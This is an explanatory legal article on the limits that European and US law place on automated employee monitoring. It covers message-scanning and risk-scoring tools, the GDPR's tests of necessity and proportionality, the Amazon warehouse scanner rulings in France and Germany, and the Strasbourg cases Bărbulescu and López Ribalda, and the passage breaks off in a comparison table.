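# Legal limits on automated employee monitoring in Europe and the United States

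## How automated monitoring works and where the law can intervene

Automated monitoring is the use of software to continuously collect data on workers and turn it into scores, alerts or rankings. It is part of algorithmic management, in which software does managers' tasks such as assigning work, evaluating it and disciplining workers. A supervisor on the shop floor could watch only some people some of the time. The labour-law scholar Marta Otto, speaking at a seminar recorded in Wolters Kluwer's *Crossroads of Labour Law and Data Protection* (2026), describes a move from episodic oversight that workers could see to continuous oversight that is increasingly opaque to them.

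Lawmakers and courts in Europe and the United States have tried to limit automated employee monitoring in several ways. Some rules require employers to justify monitoring in advance, some give elected staff representatives a veto, and some require only notice. Others forbid certain inferences, require a person to review a decision, or keep unlawfully gathered data out of court. The main European law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018 and which the UK has kept in amended form. The United States has no general equivalent.

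### What employers install

The simplest tool is the activity log, which records logins, files opened, websites visited and time spent in each program. A keystroke log goes further and stores what the worker types. *Employees as Risks* (Christl, 2024), a study of vendors' own documentation, examines a system of this kind sold by the American vendor Teramind. The system sorts activity into "productive" and "unproductive", ranks employees, and lets the employer search for everyone who typed a given string.

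Away from the desk, employers collect data through scanners, badges, vehicles and phones. GAO's *Digital Surveillance*, a 2025 report by the audit agency of the US Congress, lists app-based tracking and speed and braking sensors for drivers, and scanners, cameras and wearable devices for warehouse staff. *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (Bussewitz, 2026) describes conveyor-belt scanners that checked whether workers were inspecting hundreds of items an hour. It also reports the case of a pharmacist whose employer timed her calls and appointments, then questioned in her evaluations why she took so long with each patient. Trade association representatives told GAO that most surveillance tools were designed for safety and security and can measure productivity poorly. This matters in law because a purpose that justifies collecting data may not justify using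 it for another.

Message scanning applies keyword lists and machine-learning classifiers to what people write. Microsoft's Purview Communication Compliance scans email, Teams chats, prompts to the Copilot assistant and, through connectors, outside apps such as WhatsApp. Its ready-made classifiers cover threats, harassment and profanity, as well as "corporate sabotage" and "unauthorized disclosure".

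Risk scoring, which the security industry calls insider risk management, combines messages with file access and other behaviour to estimate how likely a worker is to break a rule or leak data. Christl found that until at least late 2023, Forcepoint, another American vendor, offered to identify employees who were in financial distress or planning to leave, as well as possible whistleblowers "in contact with media domains".

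Some tools claim to infer emotion, usually from the voice or from text. One IBM product, marketed to financial firms, looks for anger and sadness in staff conversations. A researcher told GAO that tone-recognition software in call centres could penalise workers for not sounding cheerful on calls where cheerfulness would be inappropriate, and could wrongly mark down people with accents. The boundary of this category is hard to draw. Knowable Magazine's *Your boss is watching you* (2026) describes a Burger King headset chatbot that tracks whether cashiers neglect to say please and thank you. Because the chatbot counts words, a rule against inferring emotions might not cover it.

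### One message through four stages

A firm might want software to read all staff messages and score each worker's risk of leaking data. This message-scoring example will recur because it involves nearly every rule at issue. The software takes in the text, senders, recipients and times of emails and chats, and usually other data as well. Texas A&M's *Insider Risk Management*, a page on the university's version of Microsoft's product, lists mass downloads, sign-ins from new places, resignation dates, performance issues and visits to job sites. The software produces a score for each worker, an alert when the score is high enough, and a ranking.

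Suppose a firm demotes an employee. The next month, she writes to a colleague that her manager's criticism is unfair and that she has had enough. The same week, she copies a folder to her personal cloud account.

The first stage is **collection**. The company's systems store the message and log the copying, whether or not anyone suspects her of anything.

The next stage is **inference**, which in Microsoft's system begins only after a "triggering event", such as a termination date arriving from the personnel database. Under some policies, a demotion or a poor review is enough, according to Microsoft's overview. The software then counts "indicators", such as copying files to personal storage. Other indicators come from the message scanner, which looks for "emotional outbursts" and "failure to take criticism" on the theory that bad behaviour at work can precede sabotage or leaks. Microsoft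 explains that the number of events per day, compared with set thresholds, contributes to a score of up to 100 and determines whether the alert is low, medium or high.

The trigger does not require suspicion, since a demotion can set it off without being evidence of wrongdoing. It also restricts scoring but not data collection, since the system can display a worker's activity for the previous 90 days when an administrator adds that worker manually.

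At the **decision** stage, a reviewer dismisses the alert or opens a case, which gathers the related files and emails in one place. The reviewer can send the employee a reminder, direct her to training, or pass the case to the legal team. The employer issues any formal warning or dismissal outside the software. Microsoft hides names behind pseudonyms by default and states that its message scanner triggers no action until a human investigator has looked. That assurance covers only the message scanner. Christl documents risk scores passing to other security products and automated responses that block employees from certain activities, so a score can affect a worker before any manager has considered it.

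If the firm dismisses her and she sues, the record reaches its last stage and becomes **evidence**. The employer can produce the log, the message and perhaps a recording of her screen. Forcepoint advertised its recordings as "showing employee intent" and as "admissible in a court of law". Judges decide what to admit, under rules that differ between countries, so a vendor cannot promise that its recordings will be admissible.

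The first claim is the more troubling one. A log entry showing that a folder went to a private account on Tuesday afternoon describes an event that the employee can answer. She might say that someone else was using her login, that she had permission, or that the folder held her own photographs. A score of 85 means that her conduct resembles conduct that the vendor or the employer associates with leaks. It does not identify an event she can deny, and everything that contributed to it may be lawful. Microsoft's training material says that the message scanner addresses the "language, tone, and intent" of messages, yet Microsoft also concedes that most people do not respond maliciously to a demotion or a bad review.

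Because few employees leak data, even fairly accurate software can flag mostly innocent people. In a hypothetical firm of 10,000 employees, ten will leak data this year. Software that flags nine of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag about 109 people, about 100 of whom will leak nothing. Real error rates are hard to find. Microsoft admits that false positives occur and lists their rate among its performance measures, but its overview gives no number. Firms have a duty to protect their data, and this ratio may be tolerable when a security analyst is deciding which logs to open first, but a flag is a very weak reason to dismiss someone.

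### Which rules apply at which stage

| Stage | In the message-scoring example | Main kinds of rule | When they apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | The firm stores and scans every message | Legal ground and proportionality; impact assessment; works-council rights; notice; suspicion requirements | Mostly before installation |
| Inference | The software turns messages into a risk score | Bans on certain inferences, such as emotions; limits on using sensitive data | Before and during use |
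| Decision | A manager warns or dismisses the worker | Human review; discrimination law | When the employer acts on the score |
| Evidence | The firm relies on the log or score in court | Rules on unlawfully gathered data | After the dispute begins |

Rules at the first stage have the widest reach, because a message that the firm never scans cannot produce a score, a warning or evidence. Several of them also apply before the software runs. The GDPR requires an impact assessment, a written analysis of risks, before high-risk processing starts. *Employee monitoring* (2024), by Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, lists Austria, Germany, Finland, France and the Netherlands among the countries whose laws give employee representatives a right to information and consultation on monitoring. Italy goes further for workplace cameras by requiring employers to have a collective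 agreement or, failing that, authorisation from the labour inspectorate. Rules at the later stages govern only what the employer does with data it already holds.

However, "before installation" is a less definite moment than it used to be. Aiha Nguyen of the research institute Data & Society told Bussewitz that common programs such as Microsoft Office and Zoom contain tracking features, and that IT staff are often the people who turn them on. In Microsoft's risk-scoring product, all indicators are off until an administrator selects them, but Microsoft also offers an analytics mode that evaluates an organisation's insider risks before anyone has configured a policy. A firm that already pays for the right licence could therefore begin scoring messages without installing anything. A duty to consult about new equipment covers this only if changing a setting counts as introducing a system.

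### Who enforces the rules

In Europe, the main public enforcer is the national data protection authority, such as France's CNIL, which investigates and fines breaches of the GDPR. A firm may also have a works council, a body elected by the employees with statutory rights towards management. It is distinct from a trade union, which workers join as members. In some countries the works council has a right of codetermination, so management cannot act without its agreement or a binding ruling. Disputes over warnings and dismissals go to a labour court, a court or tribunal that specialises in employment cases. There, the employer usually has to show a sufficient reason for a dismissal, and monitoring records become evidence.

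Enforcement is more scattered in the United States than in Europe. Some statutes let a state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, bring cases. Some also create a private right of action, which lets workers sue without waiting for a public agency. Under a statute without one, a worker who finds a breach can usually only complain to the agency. Most private-sector employees work "at will", which means the employer can dismiss them without giving a reason. The evidence stage therefore matters less than in Europe, because the employer seldom has to prove the conduct or performance that the score indicated.

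Federal agencies cover parts of the field, such as discrimination, union organising and workplace safety, but they told GAO that they do not track which complaints involve digital surveillance. Since January 2025, they have withdrawn their guidance on digital surveillance or put it under review. For example, in October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau advised that surveillance-based scores bought from outside companies could fall under the law on credit reports, which generally requires the worker's consent and lets the worker dispute errors. The bureau rescinded that guidance in May 2025.

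### Justification in Europe, disclosure in the United States

Under the GDPR, an employer needs a legal ground before it collects personal data and must collect no more than the purpose requires. It must also tell workers about the monitoring, but doing so does not replace the need for a legal ground. The law requires employers to justify monitoring but seldom bans it outright. Eurofound found that only a few countries explicitly outlaw keystroke loggers. Much therefore depends on how strictly a regulator or judge weighs the employer's reasons.

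American law mostly takes the opposite approach to European law. Employers can prevent most expectations of privacy from arising by giving clear notice, according to Baker McKenzie, a law firm that advises companies on monitoring. The federal Wiretap Act forbids intercepting communications unless one party consents, and it does not cover other kinds of tracking. California is the main exception, because monitoring there must also be reasonably necessary and proportionate.

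One weakness of disclosure as a limit on monitoring is that the employer writes the notice, which shapes how much privacy workers can claim to expect. Baker McKenzie recommends that American employers consider prohibiting personal use of company systems, partly because the prohibition makes intrusive monitoring easier to justify. The firm notes that even under California's stricter test, an average employee's expectations depend partly on the employer's notice. In the message-scoring example, a European employer would have to explain why it must scan everyone's messages, while in most American states a well-drafted notice would meet most of the legal requirements.

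### Why consent counts for little at work

European regulators give little weight to workers' consent as a justification for monitoring. WP29, the joint body of EU data protection authorities before the GDPR, wrote that employees are "seldom in a position to freely give, refuse or revoke consent", because they depend on the employer. The GDPR requires consent to be free, specific and informed, and as easy to withdraw as to give. The British trade union Community (2021) gave its members only a narrow example of valid consent, an anonymous opt-in survey with no consequences for those who don't take part.

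Message scoring could hardly meet that standard. The employer would have to stop scanning the messages of any worker who withdrew consent, without penalizing them, but an employer looking for leakers would be tempted to treat the withdrawal as a warning sign. Every message also involves at least one other person, and the sender cannot consent for them.

Even a truly free choice would not solve another problem. These systems identify what is unusual by comparing a worker with colleagues, so one person's data help set the standard for the rest. In Wolters Kluwer's record of the seminar, Otto makes this point and argues that individual rights alone cannot deal with such harms. She proposes giving workers' representatives binding powers over the systems, and finds that current law largely lacks such powers.

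In the United States, a worker's signature can serve as consent under the Wiretap Act and as the acknowledgement that New York's notice law requires at hiring, although American workers are under much the same pressure to sign as European ones. European employers can rely on consent only in exceptional cases, so they generally need another legal ground. For security monitoring, this is usually legitimate interest, which permits processing the employer needs unless the workers' interests outweigh the employer's. The employer must therefore show that it needs to read everyone's messages.

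## The GDPR's test of necessity and proportionality

To show that monitoring is necessary, a European employer has to work through several articles of the GDPR. It must have a legal ground (Article 6), name a purpose and use only the data needed for it (Article 5), and tell workers what it is doing (Articles 13 and 14). Where the risk is high, it must also write an impact assessment before monitoring starts (Article 35). Article 88 allows each country to add its own employment rules. Regulators and courts assess proportionality throughout these steps, although no article has that heading. They consider whether the monitoring suits its aim, whether something less intrusive would do, and whether the burden on workers is even then excessive.

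The employer applies the test first, and the GDPR normally lets it act on its conclusion without anyone's permission. A regulator or judge may disagree years later. Regulators and judges may also disagree with each other, as they did in France and Germany over the handheld scanners in Amazon's warehouses.

### The legal ground

Article 6 lists six grounds for processing personal data. The first, consent, is seldom valid between employer and employee. The second covers what the employer needs to perform the contract, such as using bank details to pay wages, and the third covers legal duties, such as recording working hours where the law requires it. The fourth and fifth, protecting someone's life and carrying out a public task, rarely help a private firm. Most automated monitoring therefore rests on the sixth, legitimate interest.

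The EU Court of Justice allows an employer to rely on legitimate interest only if the interest is real and lawful, the processing is necessary to pursue it, and the worker's rights and interests do not outweigh it. Employers seldom fail the first condition, since preventing theft, protecting data and running a warehouse efficiently all count.

Necessity is harder to define. The EU Court asks whether the employer could reasonably achieve its aim just as effectively by less intrusive means. An employer can therefore rule out a milder alternative by showing that it works less well. French law has at times been stricter. *Surveillance des salariés* (2018), a case report in a French labour-law journal, describes a December 2017 ruling by the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. The court held that tracking vehicles to check working hours was excessive unless the employer had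 no other means of checking them, even a less effective one. Under that rule, an employer that could use timesheets could not track vehicles for this purpose, even though timesheets are easier to falsify, whereas the EU Court's test might allow the tracking.

Judges answer the third question case by case, considering how sensitive the data are, how continuous the monitoring is, what workers could reasonably expect, and what happens to them as a result. A worker can also object to processing based on legitimate interest (Article 21), and the employer must then stop unless it can show compelling reasons to continue.

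### Purpose, quantity and time

Article 5 governs what the employer does with data once it has a legal ground for processing them. Under the principle of purpose limitation, it must collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not later use them in ways incompatible with those purposes. If a warehouse records scans to locate parcels, it cannot assume that it may also use them to rank staff. It has to consider how closely the two purposes are linked, what workers would expect, and how the new use could affect them.

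Data minimisation, also in Article 5, limits data to what is necessary for the purpose. It applies to whether the employer collects data at all, how detailed the data are, and how many people can see them. A related principle limits how long the employer may keep data in a form that identifies people. Under Article 5, the employer must also prove that it complies, so gaps in its explanation count against it.

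Applying each of these principles means comparing the data with the purpose, which the employer defines. A vague purpose, such as "efficiency", may fail because it gives a regulator little to assess the data against. An employer can also define the purpose so narrowly that almost any tool looks necessary, because nothing else does exactly what that tool does.

Breaches of Articles 5 and 6 carry the GDPR's higher maximum fine, which is €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. A regulator can also order the employer to stop processing or erase the data, which may matter more than a fine to a firm that has built its operations around the monitoring system.

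### Telling workers and writing down the risks

Article 13 applies when an employer collects data directly from the worker. At the time of collection, the employer must tell the worker its purposes, its legal ground, the interest it relies on, who will receive the data and how long it will keep them. Article 14 applies when the data come from another source, such as a former employer. It gives the employer up to a month to inform the worker, and excuses it from doing so where that would take disproportionate effort or seriously impair the aim of the processing. An employer that wants to monitor workers without telling them therefore has a reason to argue that Article 14 applies.

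Software that records behaviour does not clearly fall under either Article 13 or Article 14 of the GDPR, because the worker does not actively provide the data. The CJEU addressed this problem in *Arrêt de la Cour (première chambre)* (2025), a case about ticket inspectors in Stockholm who wore body cameras. It held that Article 13 applies, so the transport company must inform passengers when it films them. The reasoning should extend to keystroke loggers and message scanners, which also collect data directly from the person being monitored.

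Article 35 requires the impact assessment for high-risk processing, and one of its examples is close to automated monitoring: a systematic and extensive evaluation of people by automated means, leading to decisions that significantly affect them. WP29's guidance lists nine signs of high risk, two of which are usually enough to require an assessment. Under the guidance, any systematic monitoring of staff shows two, because the monitoring is systematic and employees count as vulnerable.

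The assessment must describe the system and its purposes, explain why the processing is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks and set out measures to address them. The employer should ask workers or their representatives for their views "where appropriate". If a high risk remains despite the measures, the employer must consult the data protection authority before the processing starts.

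The assessment depends heavily on the employer's candour. The firm writes it, or pays a consultant to, decides whether the remaining risk is high, and has no duty to publish anything. The assessment matters most when a regulator inspects the firm. If the firm never wrote one, the regulator can establish a breach without having to argue about proportionality, although the maximum fine is lower, at €10 million or 2% of turnover.

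### What national rules and works agreements can change

Article 88 lets member states adopt "more specific rules" for employees' data, either by law or through collective agreements, including works agreements between a works council and management. Germany relied heavily on this article. Section 26 of its Federal Data Protection Act allowed employers to process data where necessary for the employment relationship, and the state of Hesse had a nearly identical provision for its public servants.

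The Hesse provision reached the EU Court in case C-34/21 after the state's schools began streaming lessons by video during the pandemic. The education ministry had not asked teachers for consent, and a teachers' staff committee objected. In March 2023 the Court held that a national rule counts as "more specific" only if its content differs from the general rules of the GDPR. The rule must also contain suitable and specific measures to protect workers' dignity, interests and fundamental rights, with particular regard to transparency, transfers of data within a corporate group, and monitoring systems at work. A provision that merely repeats the requirement of necessity fails both conditions. National courts must disregard it unless it qualifies under Article 6 as the basis for a legal duty or a public task.

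The judgment did not strike down the federal provision, which was not before the Court, but its wording was so similar to that of the provision at issue that few lawyers expected it to survive. DFN (2023), Germany's research network, wrote in its legal newsletter that the country's employee data protection was "auf der Kippe", or on the brink. The practical loss for monitoring was smaller than this suggests, because German employers could rely instead on Article 6, which also has a necessity test.

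The next case tested whether an employer and a works council could agree on a lower standard. A German company managed staff data with software on its own systems. In 2017, according to heise online's *Too much data in the cloud*, its group planned to move to Workday, a cloud-based personnel system. The company and its works council signed a temporary agreement that allowed certain data, such as names and work email addresses, to go into Workday for testing. The company also transferred data that the agreement did not list, including salaries, home addresses and tax numbers. One employee sued. According to the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *8 AZR 209/21 (A)* (2022), he chaired the works council that had signed the agreement.

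Germany's Federal Labour Court, the Bundesarbeitsgericht, asked the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) what an agreement between an employer and a works council could permit. In *MK v K GmbH* (2024), the CJEU answered that the agreement must comply with the GDPR's principles in Article 5, its grounds for processing in Article 6 and its restrictions on sensitive data in Article 9. It also held that courts may fully review whether the processing is necessary. German labour courts had largely allowed the two sides a margin of judgement on this, according to *European Court of Justice*, an analysis of the ruling by the law firm CMS. A works council often knows the workplace better than a judge, as employers had argued, but it can also trade privacy for something else its members want, and an individual worker may have had no say in the bargain.

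The case then returned to Germany, where the Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) ruled on 8 May 2025. It found the extra transfers unnecessary and treated the employee's loss of control over his data as harm in itself, as CMS's *EuGH* explains. He had asked for €3,000 and received €200 plus interest. Under the operative part of the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *8 AZR 209/21*, he also had to pay fourteen fifteenths of the costs of the two appeals.

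Conventus Law asks whether the court missed the chance for a landmark ruling. The employee had stopped contesting the transfers that the agreement covered, so the judges did not have to decide whether the agreement met the GDPR's standard. He won because the employer transferred more data than the agreement listed, which is easier to prove than a lack of necessity.

Workers elsewhere may not get even €200. In December 2025, Denmark's Supreme Court rejected claims over a stolen laptop that held data on about 20,000 residents of a municipality, according to ACA-Europe's digest of national rulings, *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026). Nobody had shown that outsiders had opened the files, and the judges required any fear of misuse to have an objective basis. In monitoring cases, the employer itself reads the data, so workers need not speculate about whether a thief has read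 it. Even so, a claim worth a few hundred euros will rarely justify a lawsuit unless many workers sue together.

### Amazon's scanners in France

The most detailed application of the test to automated monitoring comes from the case of Amazon France Logistique, which runs the group's large French warehouses. Each worker carries a scanner that records tasks such as shelving, retrieving or packing an item. The company used this data to calculate indicators of each worker's quality of work, productivity and inactivity. The CNIL began to investigate after press reports, and also received complaints from employees. It inspected the company's offices and two warehouses in November 2019.

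The case centred on three indicators. "Stow Machine Gun" registered an error when someone shelving goods scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, on the theory that very fast scanning leads to mistakes. "Idle time" registered any scanner inactive for ten minutes or more. "Latency under ten minutes" registered interruptions of one to ten minutes.

Amazon's supervisors used the results to move people between tasks as orders rose and fell, and to help those who were struggling. The company also used the data to plan shifts, assess each worker every week and decide who needed training. Amazon argued that the system let it shift work between teams during a peak in orders, so that the teams could keep handling orders safely.

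The CNIL did not dispute that the pressures of the business could justify the scanners or precise monitoring of how goods moved. It objected to the three indicators because Amazon already had many others, for individuals and for groups, that it could use to secure quality and safety. Given these alternatives, the CNIL found that measuring speed to the second and recording interruptions of a minute was excessive, since a worker might have to account for any pause, however brief. It concluded that legitimate interest could not support the three indicators, so Amazon had no legal ground for them under Article 6.

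The CNIL's second objection was that Amazon kept all the data and indicators, for both permanent and temporary staff, for 31 days. It found that live data and a selection of weekly totals are enough for a supervisor to reassign or help someone during a shift, and that weekly figures for each worker are enough to plan teams, assess performance and identify training needs. Because none of these tasks requires every detail of what a person did over the past month, the CNIL concluded that Amazon had breached the data minimisation principle in Article 5.

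Amazon also committed lesser breaches. Until April 2020, it did not ensure that temporary workers received its privacy policy before the scanners began collecting their data. It gave staff and visitors incomplete information about video surveillance, and several people shared one account with a weak password for the video software.

The CNIL fined the company €32 million on 27 December 2023. In setting the amount, it stressed that the monitoring was exhaustive and permanent, put several thousand people under continuous pressure, and gave Amazon an advantage over competitors. The CNIL left the scanners in place and found no legal ground for three of the many indicators, so the decision was narrower than the broad condemnation some commentators read into it. Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*, for example, describes most of the data collection as lacking a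 legitimate interest.

### What the Conseil d'État overturned

Amazon appealed, and on 23 December 2025 the Conseil d'État annulled the CNIL's findings on all three indicators (case no. 492830). According to ACA-Europe, the judges held that the indicators went no further than the company's legitimate interests required and did not excessively harm workers' privacy or their right to healthy and safe working conditions.

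PPC Land, a trade news site that quotes the judgment at length, reports the court's reasoning on each indicator. The speed indicator applied to one of four "direct tasks", shelving goods in storage areas. It was meant to reveal two actions separated by "a particularly short, possibly abnormal, interval of time", so that someone could look for a misplaced item. In the court's view, it did not pressure anyone to work at a particular speed. The idle-time indicator appeared only after more than ten consecutive minutes without a scan, so short or frequent pauses did not trigger it, and it did not affect statutory breaks.

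The court and the CNIL seem to describe the third indicator very differently. In its summary, the CNIL refers to interruptions of between one and ten minutes, which sounds like a record of every short pause in the day. According to PPC Land, the judges described a measure that operated just before and after scheduled breaks, and approved it because of that limited scope. The two descriptions are compatible if the indicator counted short interruptions only around breaks, but then the CNIL's summary would have made it sound considerably more intrusive than it was.

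The court upheld the finding on storage. Amazon had to prove that it needed to keep each indicator for the full 31 days for each of its purposes, and it had not done so. The court called this serious negligence, given the volume of data. Amazon had not contested the breaches concerning temporary workers and video surveillance, and these also counted towards the penalty. The court reduced the fine to €15 million.

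| | Threshold | CNIL, December 2023 | Conseil d'État, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning too fast | Less than 1.25 seconds between two items | No legal ground | Lawful |
| Idle time | Ten minutes or more without a scan | No legal ground | Lawful |
| Short interruptions | One to ten minutes | No legal ground | Lawful |
| Storage of all indicators | 31 days | Breach of data minimisation | Breach upheld |
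| Fine | | €32 million | €15 million |

French employers may therefore take detailed measurements if each one has a narrow and genuine use, but they need to justify the whole period for which they keep the results. The judgment does not set a maximum retention period, so a company that could explain why it needs a particular indicator for 31 days or longer might still win.

### The same dispute in Germany

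Amazon's warehouse at Winsen, south of Hamburg, also uses hand scanners to record and evaluate the steps of workers' tasks (DFN podcast, 2023). The data protection authority of Lower Saxony ordered the company to stop continuously collecting up-to-date performance data on individual workers. Amazon sued, and on 9 February 2023 the Administrative Court of Hanover annulled the order (case 10 A 6199/20).

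The court accepted that Amazon needed current figures to steer the flow of goods, because a delay at one station quickly affects the next. It also accepted using the figures to decide whom to train and to give managers an objective basis for feedback and personnel decisions. It acknowledged that continuous measurement puts workers under pressure, but found this tolerable because Amazon collected the data openly, and the data concerned performance at work and did not extend to private life or communications.

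Barbara Thiel, who then headed the authority, disagreed with the judgment. In LfD Niedersachsen's *Urteil zur Beschäftigtendatenerhebung bei Amazon Winsen* (2023), a statement issued the next day, she maintained that workers' personality rights, which German law derives from human dignity, outweighed the company's commercial interests. Correctiv's *Nach Urteil zur Mitarbeiterkontrolle bei Amazon* reports that the authority appealed.

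Seven weeks after the Hanover ruling, the EU Court decided the Hesse case and undermined the German provision on which the administrative judges had relied. This weakens the Hanover ruling as a precedent, but its result probably still holds, because a court that weighed the same facts under legitimate interest would face much the same questions about need and burden.

### Why similar scanners got different answers

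The outcomes differed partly because the regulators challenged different things. Lower Saxony's regulator tried to stop continuous data collection, so the Hanover court had to accept or reject the core of a system the warehouse depended on. Amazon had a strong case that it could not route goods with old data. The CNIL accepted from the start that Amazon needed current data for this, and objected to particular indicators and to the storage period. The Conseil d'État disagreed about the indicators but upheld the objection to storage and almost half the fine.

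The definition of the purpose mattered at least as much. The CNIL defined it as quality and safety in the warehouse, which Amazon could pursue in many ways without timing each scan. The Conseil d'État looked at the purpose of each indicator. If the purpose is to find items that someone may have shelved too hastily, an alert for hasty shelving is close to indispensable. Neither description is false, and nothing in the GDPR determines how broadly to state a purpose, even though the breadth can decide the case.

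The CNIL and the French judges also assessed the burden on workers differently. The CNIL considered that the indicators might lead to workers having to justify any pause, while the judges looked at when each indicator actually appeared. The judges' approach keeps a regulator from condemning a system for something it does not do, but it can miss the indicators' combined effect. Workers experience all the indicators at once, and measures that are each tolerable can together amount to constant surveillance. The CNIL gave weight to this effect when it described the monitoring as exhaustive and permanent, whereas the court, in the reasons PPC Land reports, assessed the indicators one at a time.

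Germany and France conflict on how much data an employer may use to assess workers. The Hanover court accepted continuously collected data as a basis for feedback and personnel decisions. In France, Amazon lost partly because it could not show why it needed a month of data from every indicator to assess workers. An employer with warehouses in both countries could therefore need different storage settings for the same software.

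No institution had to reconcile the results. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, lists the French matter as a national case, so the procedure for settling cross-border cases did not apply. The Conseil d'État also declined to refer questions to the EU Court because it saw no reasonable doubt about the law, which is surprising given that it had just disagreed with an experienced regulator about the test.

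### The message-scoring example

In the message-scoring example, the firm would rely on legitimate interest. Its aim is sound, so the first difficulty is showing that the scoring is necessary. The firm could instead restrict access to sensitive files, block uploads to private accounts, or scan outgoing attachments for confidential material. Employees could then write to each other without software scoring their mood.

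The firm would reply that these measures catch a leak only as it happens, whereas a score gives early warning. Whether that matters again depends on the purpose. The alternatives look good if the purpose is to prevent leaks, but only some kind of prediction can identify future leakers before they act. A court that followed the Conseil d'État's method might accept this narrower purpose, but the firm would still have to prove that the score predicts leaks, because software that does not achieve its aim cannot be necessary for it. A score that rises because a message sounds angry relies on the assumption that angry people are more likely to leak.

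The balance of interests is also much less favourable to the firm than it was in the warehouse cases. The Hanover court accepted the warehouse scanners partly because they did not capture private communications, which a message scanner does. The French indicators responded to narrow events during particular tasks, while the message scanner would process every message from everyone. Some of those messages will mention an illness or a union meeting, and Article 9 prohibits processing such sensitive data unless the firm can also satisfy one of its exceptions.

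Purpose limitation would apply both to the data that goes into a security score and to how the firm uses the score. The firm holds performance reviews and records of demotions to manage staff. Feeding these into a security score, as Microsoft's product allows, is a new use that the firm would have to justify. If it then consulted the scores when choosing whom to promote or make redundant, it would be using security data for a purpose almost unrelated to security.

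The 31-day finding may be the most difficult precedent for the firm. Risk scoring depends on a worker's past activity, and Microsoft's product can show 90 days of it. For each indicator, the firm would have to explain why it needs that much data and why summaries or a shorter period would not be enough. It could not justify the 90 days by saying that this was the default setting.

Under Article 13, the employer would have to tell staff about the scanning and scoring from the start. It would also have to find a way to inform outside correspondents and carry out an impact assessment that accounts for false alerts. If warnings followed from the score without real human involvement, Article 22's limits on automated decisions would also apply. In Germany, a works agreement could set conditions, such as restricting who sees the scores, but after *K GmbH* it could not make unnecessary scanning lawful.

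The full version, which reads everything and scores every employee, would probably fail the test. This is a prediction from the two Amazon cases, which involved data far less private than the content of messages. A narrower system has much better prospects. It might log transfers of confidential files, raise an alert when someone sends an unusual number to a private account, and let a security analyst read related messages only after that. Such a system would record that the demoted employee copied a folder to her personal cloud account, but an analyst could read her complaint about her manager only if there was a reason to look.

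## When an employer may search for misconduct without suspicion

An employer that lets an analyst read messages only after an unusual file transfer has a reason for suspicion before it searches. European law does not always require one, and no Europe-wide rule forbids employers to examine data without suspicion. Courts have required a concrete suspicion mainly for the most intrusive methods, such as hidden cameras and keystroke loggers, and have tolerated lighter checks without one.

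Much of this law comes from the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which is not an EU institution. It hears complaints against states that have signed the European Convention on Human Rights, including the UK. Article 8 of the Convention protects private life and correspondence. A worker cannot sue a private employer in this court. She must first sue the employer in her own country and, if she loses, argue in Strasbourg that the country's courts failed to protect her. The court's rulings on monitoring therefore concern how national judges must reason, and only indirectly what employers may install.

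### Private messages in Bucharest

The leading case on messages is the European Court of Human Rights' *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017). Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer, had opened a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers' questions. The company's rules banned personal use of its computers but did not say it might monitor messages. In early July 2007, the company circulated a notice about a colleague it had dismissed, partly for private use of the internet and telephone. The notice warned staff, "Your misconduct will be carefully monitored and punished!" Bărbulescu signed it sometime between 3 and 13 July. The employer recorded his messages in real time from 5 to 13 July, so he may have signed after the recording began.

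On the afternoon of 13 July, the employer showed him charts in which his internet use exceeded his colleagues'. He replied that he had used Messenger only for work. Fifty minutes later, the employer presented him with 45 pages of his messages to his brother and his fiancée, some of them intimate. It dismissed him on 1 August. A Romanian court upheld the dismissal, reasoning that reading the messages was the only way to check his claim, but the company had already been recording him for more than a week when he made it.

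A first panel of Strasbourg judges found no violation, by six votes to one. The Grand Chamber, a larger panel that rehears important cases, disagreed by eleven votes to six. It told national courts to weigh six factors:

- **Notice.** Did the employer tell the worker in advance, and clearly, what kind of monitoring to expect?
- **Extent.** Did it monitor only the flow of messages or also their content, all of them or some, for how long, and how many people saw the results?
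- **Reasons.** Did it have legitimate reasons? Reading content needs weightier ones.
- **Alternatives.** Could it have achieved its aim without reading the full content?
- **Consequences.** What happened to the worker, and did the employer use the results for its declared aim?
- **Safeguards.** Did the worker have adequate protection, in particular against an employer reading content without prior warning?

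To justify monitoring, the Romanian court had mentioned the risk that employees might damage IT systems, break the law online or disclose trade secrets. The Grand Chamber called these risks "theoretical" because nothing suggested that Bărbulescu had exposed the company to any of them. A firm that scores all messages for the risk of leaks relies on the same kind of general fear.

The Grand Chamber's judgment in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* does not require an employer to suspect misconduct before monitoring. The employer's reasons are one of six factors, and the Grand Chamber faulted the Romanian courts for not weighing the factors properly. It did not decide what result a proper weighing would have produced, so an employer with better reasons than this one could still win without suspecting anybody. It also found that a ban on personal use is not enough to justify monitoring, since "an employer's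 instructions cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero".

Although Bărbulescu won, the court awarded him only €1,365, for costs, which Romania had to pay rather than the employer. He had claimed about €60,000 for lost pay and €200,000 for distress. The court rejected the claim for lost pay because it saw no causal link between that loss and the violation, and it treated the finding of a violation as sufficient compensation for the distress.

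### Hidden cameras in a Spanish supermarket

Two years later, in *López Ribalda and Others v. Spain* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights accepted monitoring that the employer had kept secret. The manager of a supermarket near Barcelona had noticed that stock and sales did not match. The losses came to more than €82,000 between February and June 2009. On 15 June he installed visible cameras at the entrances and exits and told staff about them. He also hid cameras above the tills and told nobody, although Spanish law required him to inform the people he filmed.

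Within ten days, the hidden cameras had recorded employees letting customers and colleagues leave with goods they had not paid for. Some cashiers scanned the items and then cancelled the purchases. The company dismissed fourteen people, five of whom took their case to the European Court of Human Rights. A panel of the court first found a violation of Article 8. The Grand Chamber reversed that finding and held that the Spanish courts had struck an acceptable balance.

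| Factor | *Bărbulescu* | *López Ribalda* |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | No clear advance warning that the employer might read messages | Staff knew about the visible cameras only |
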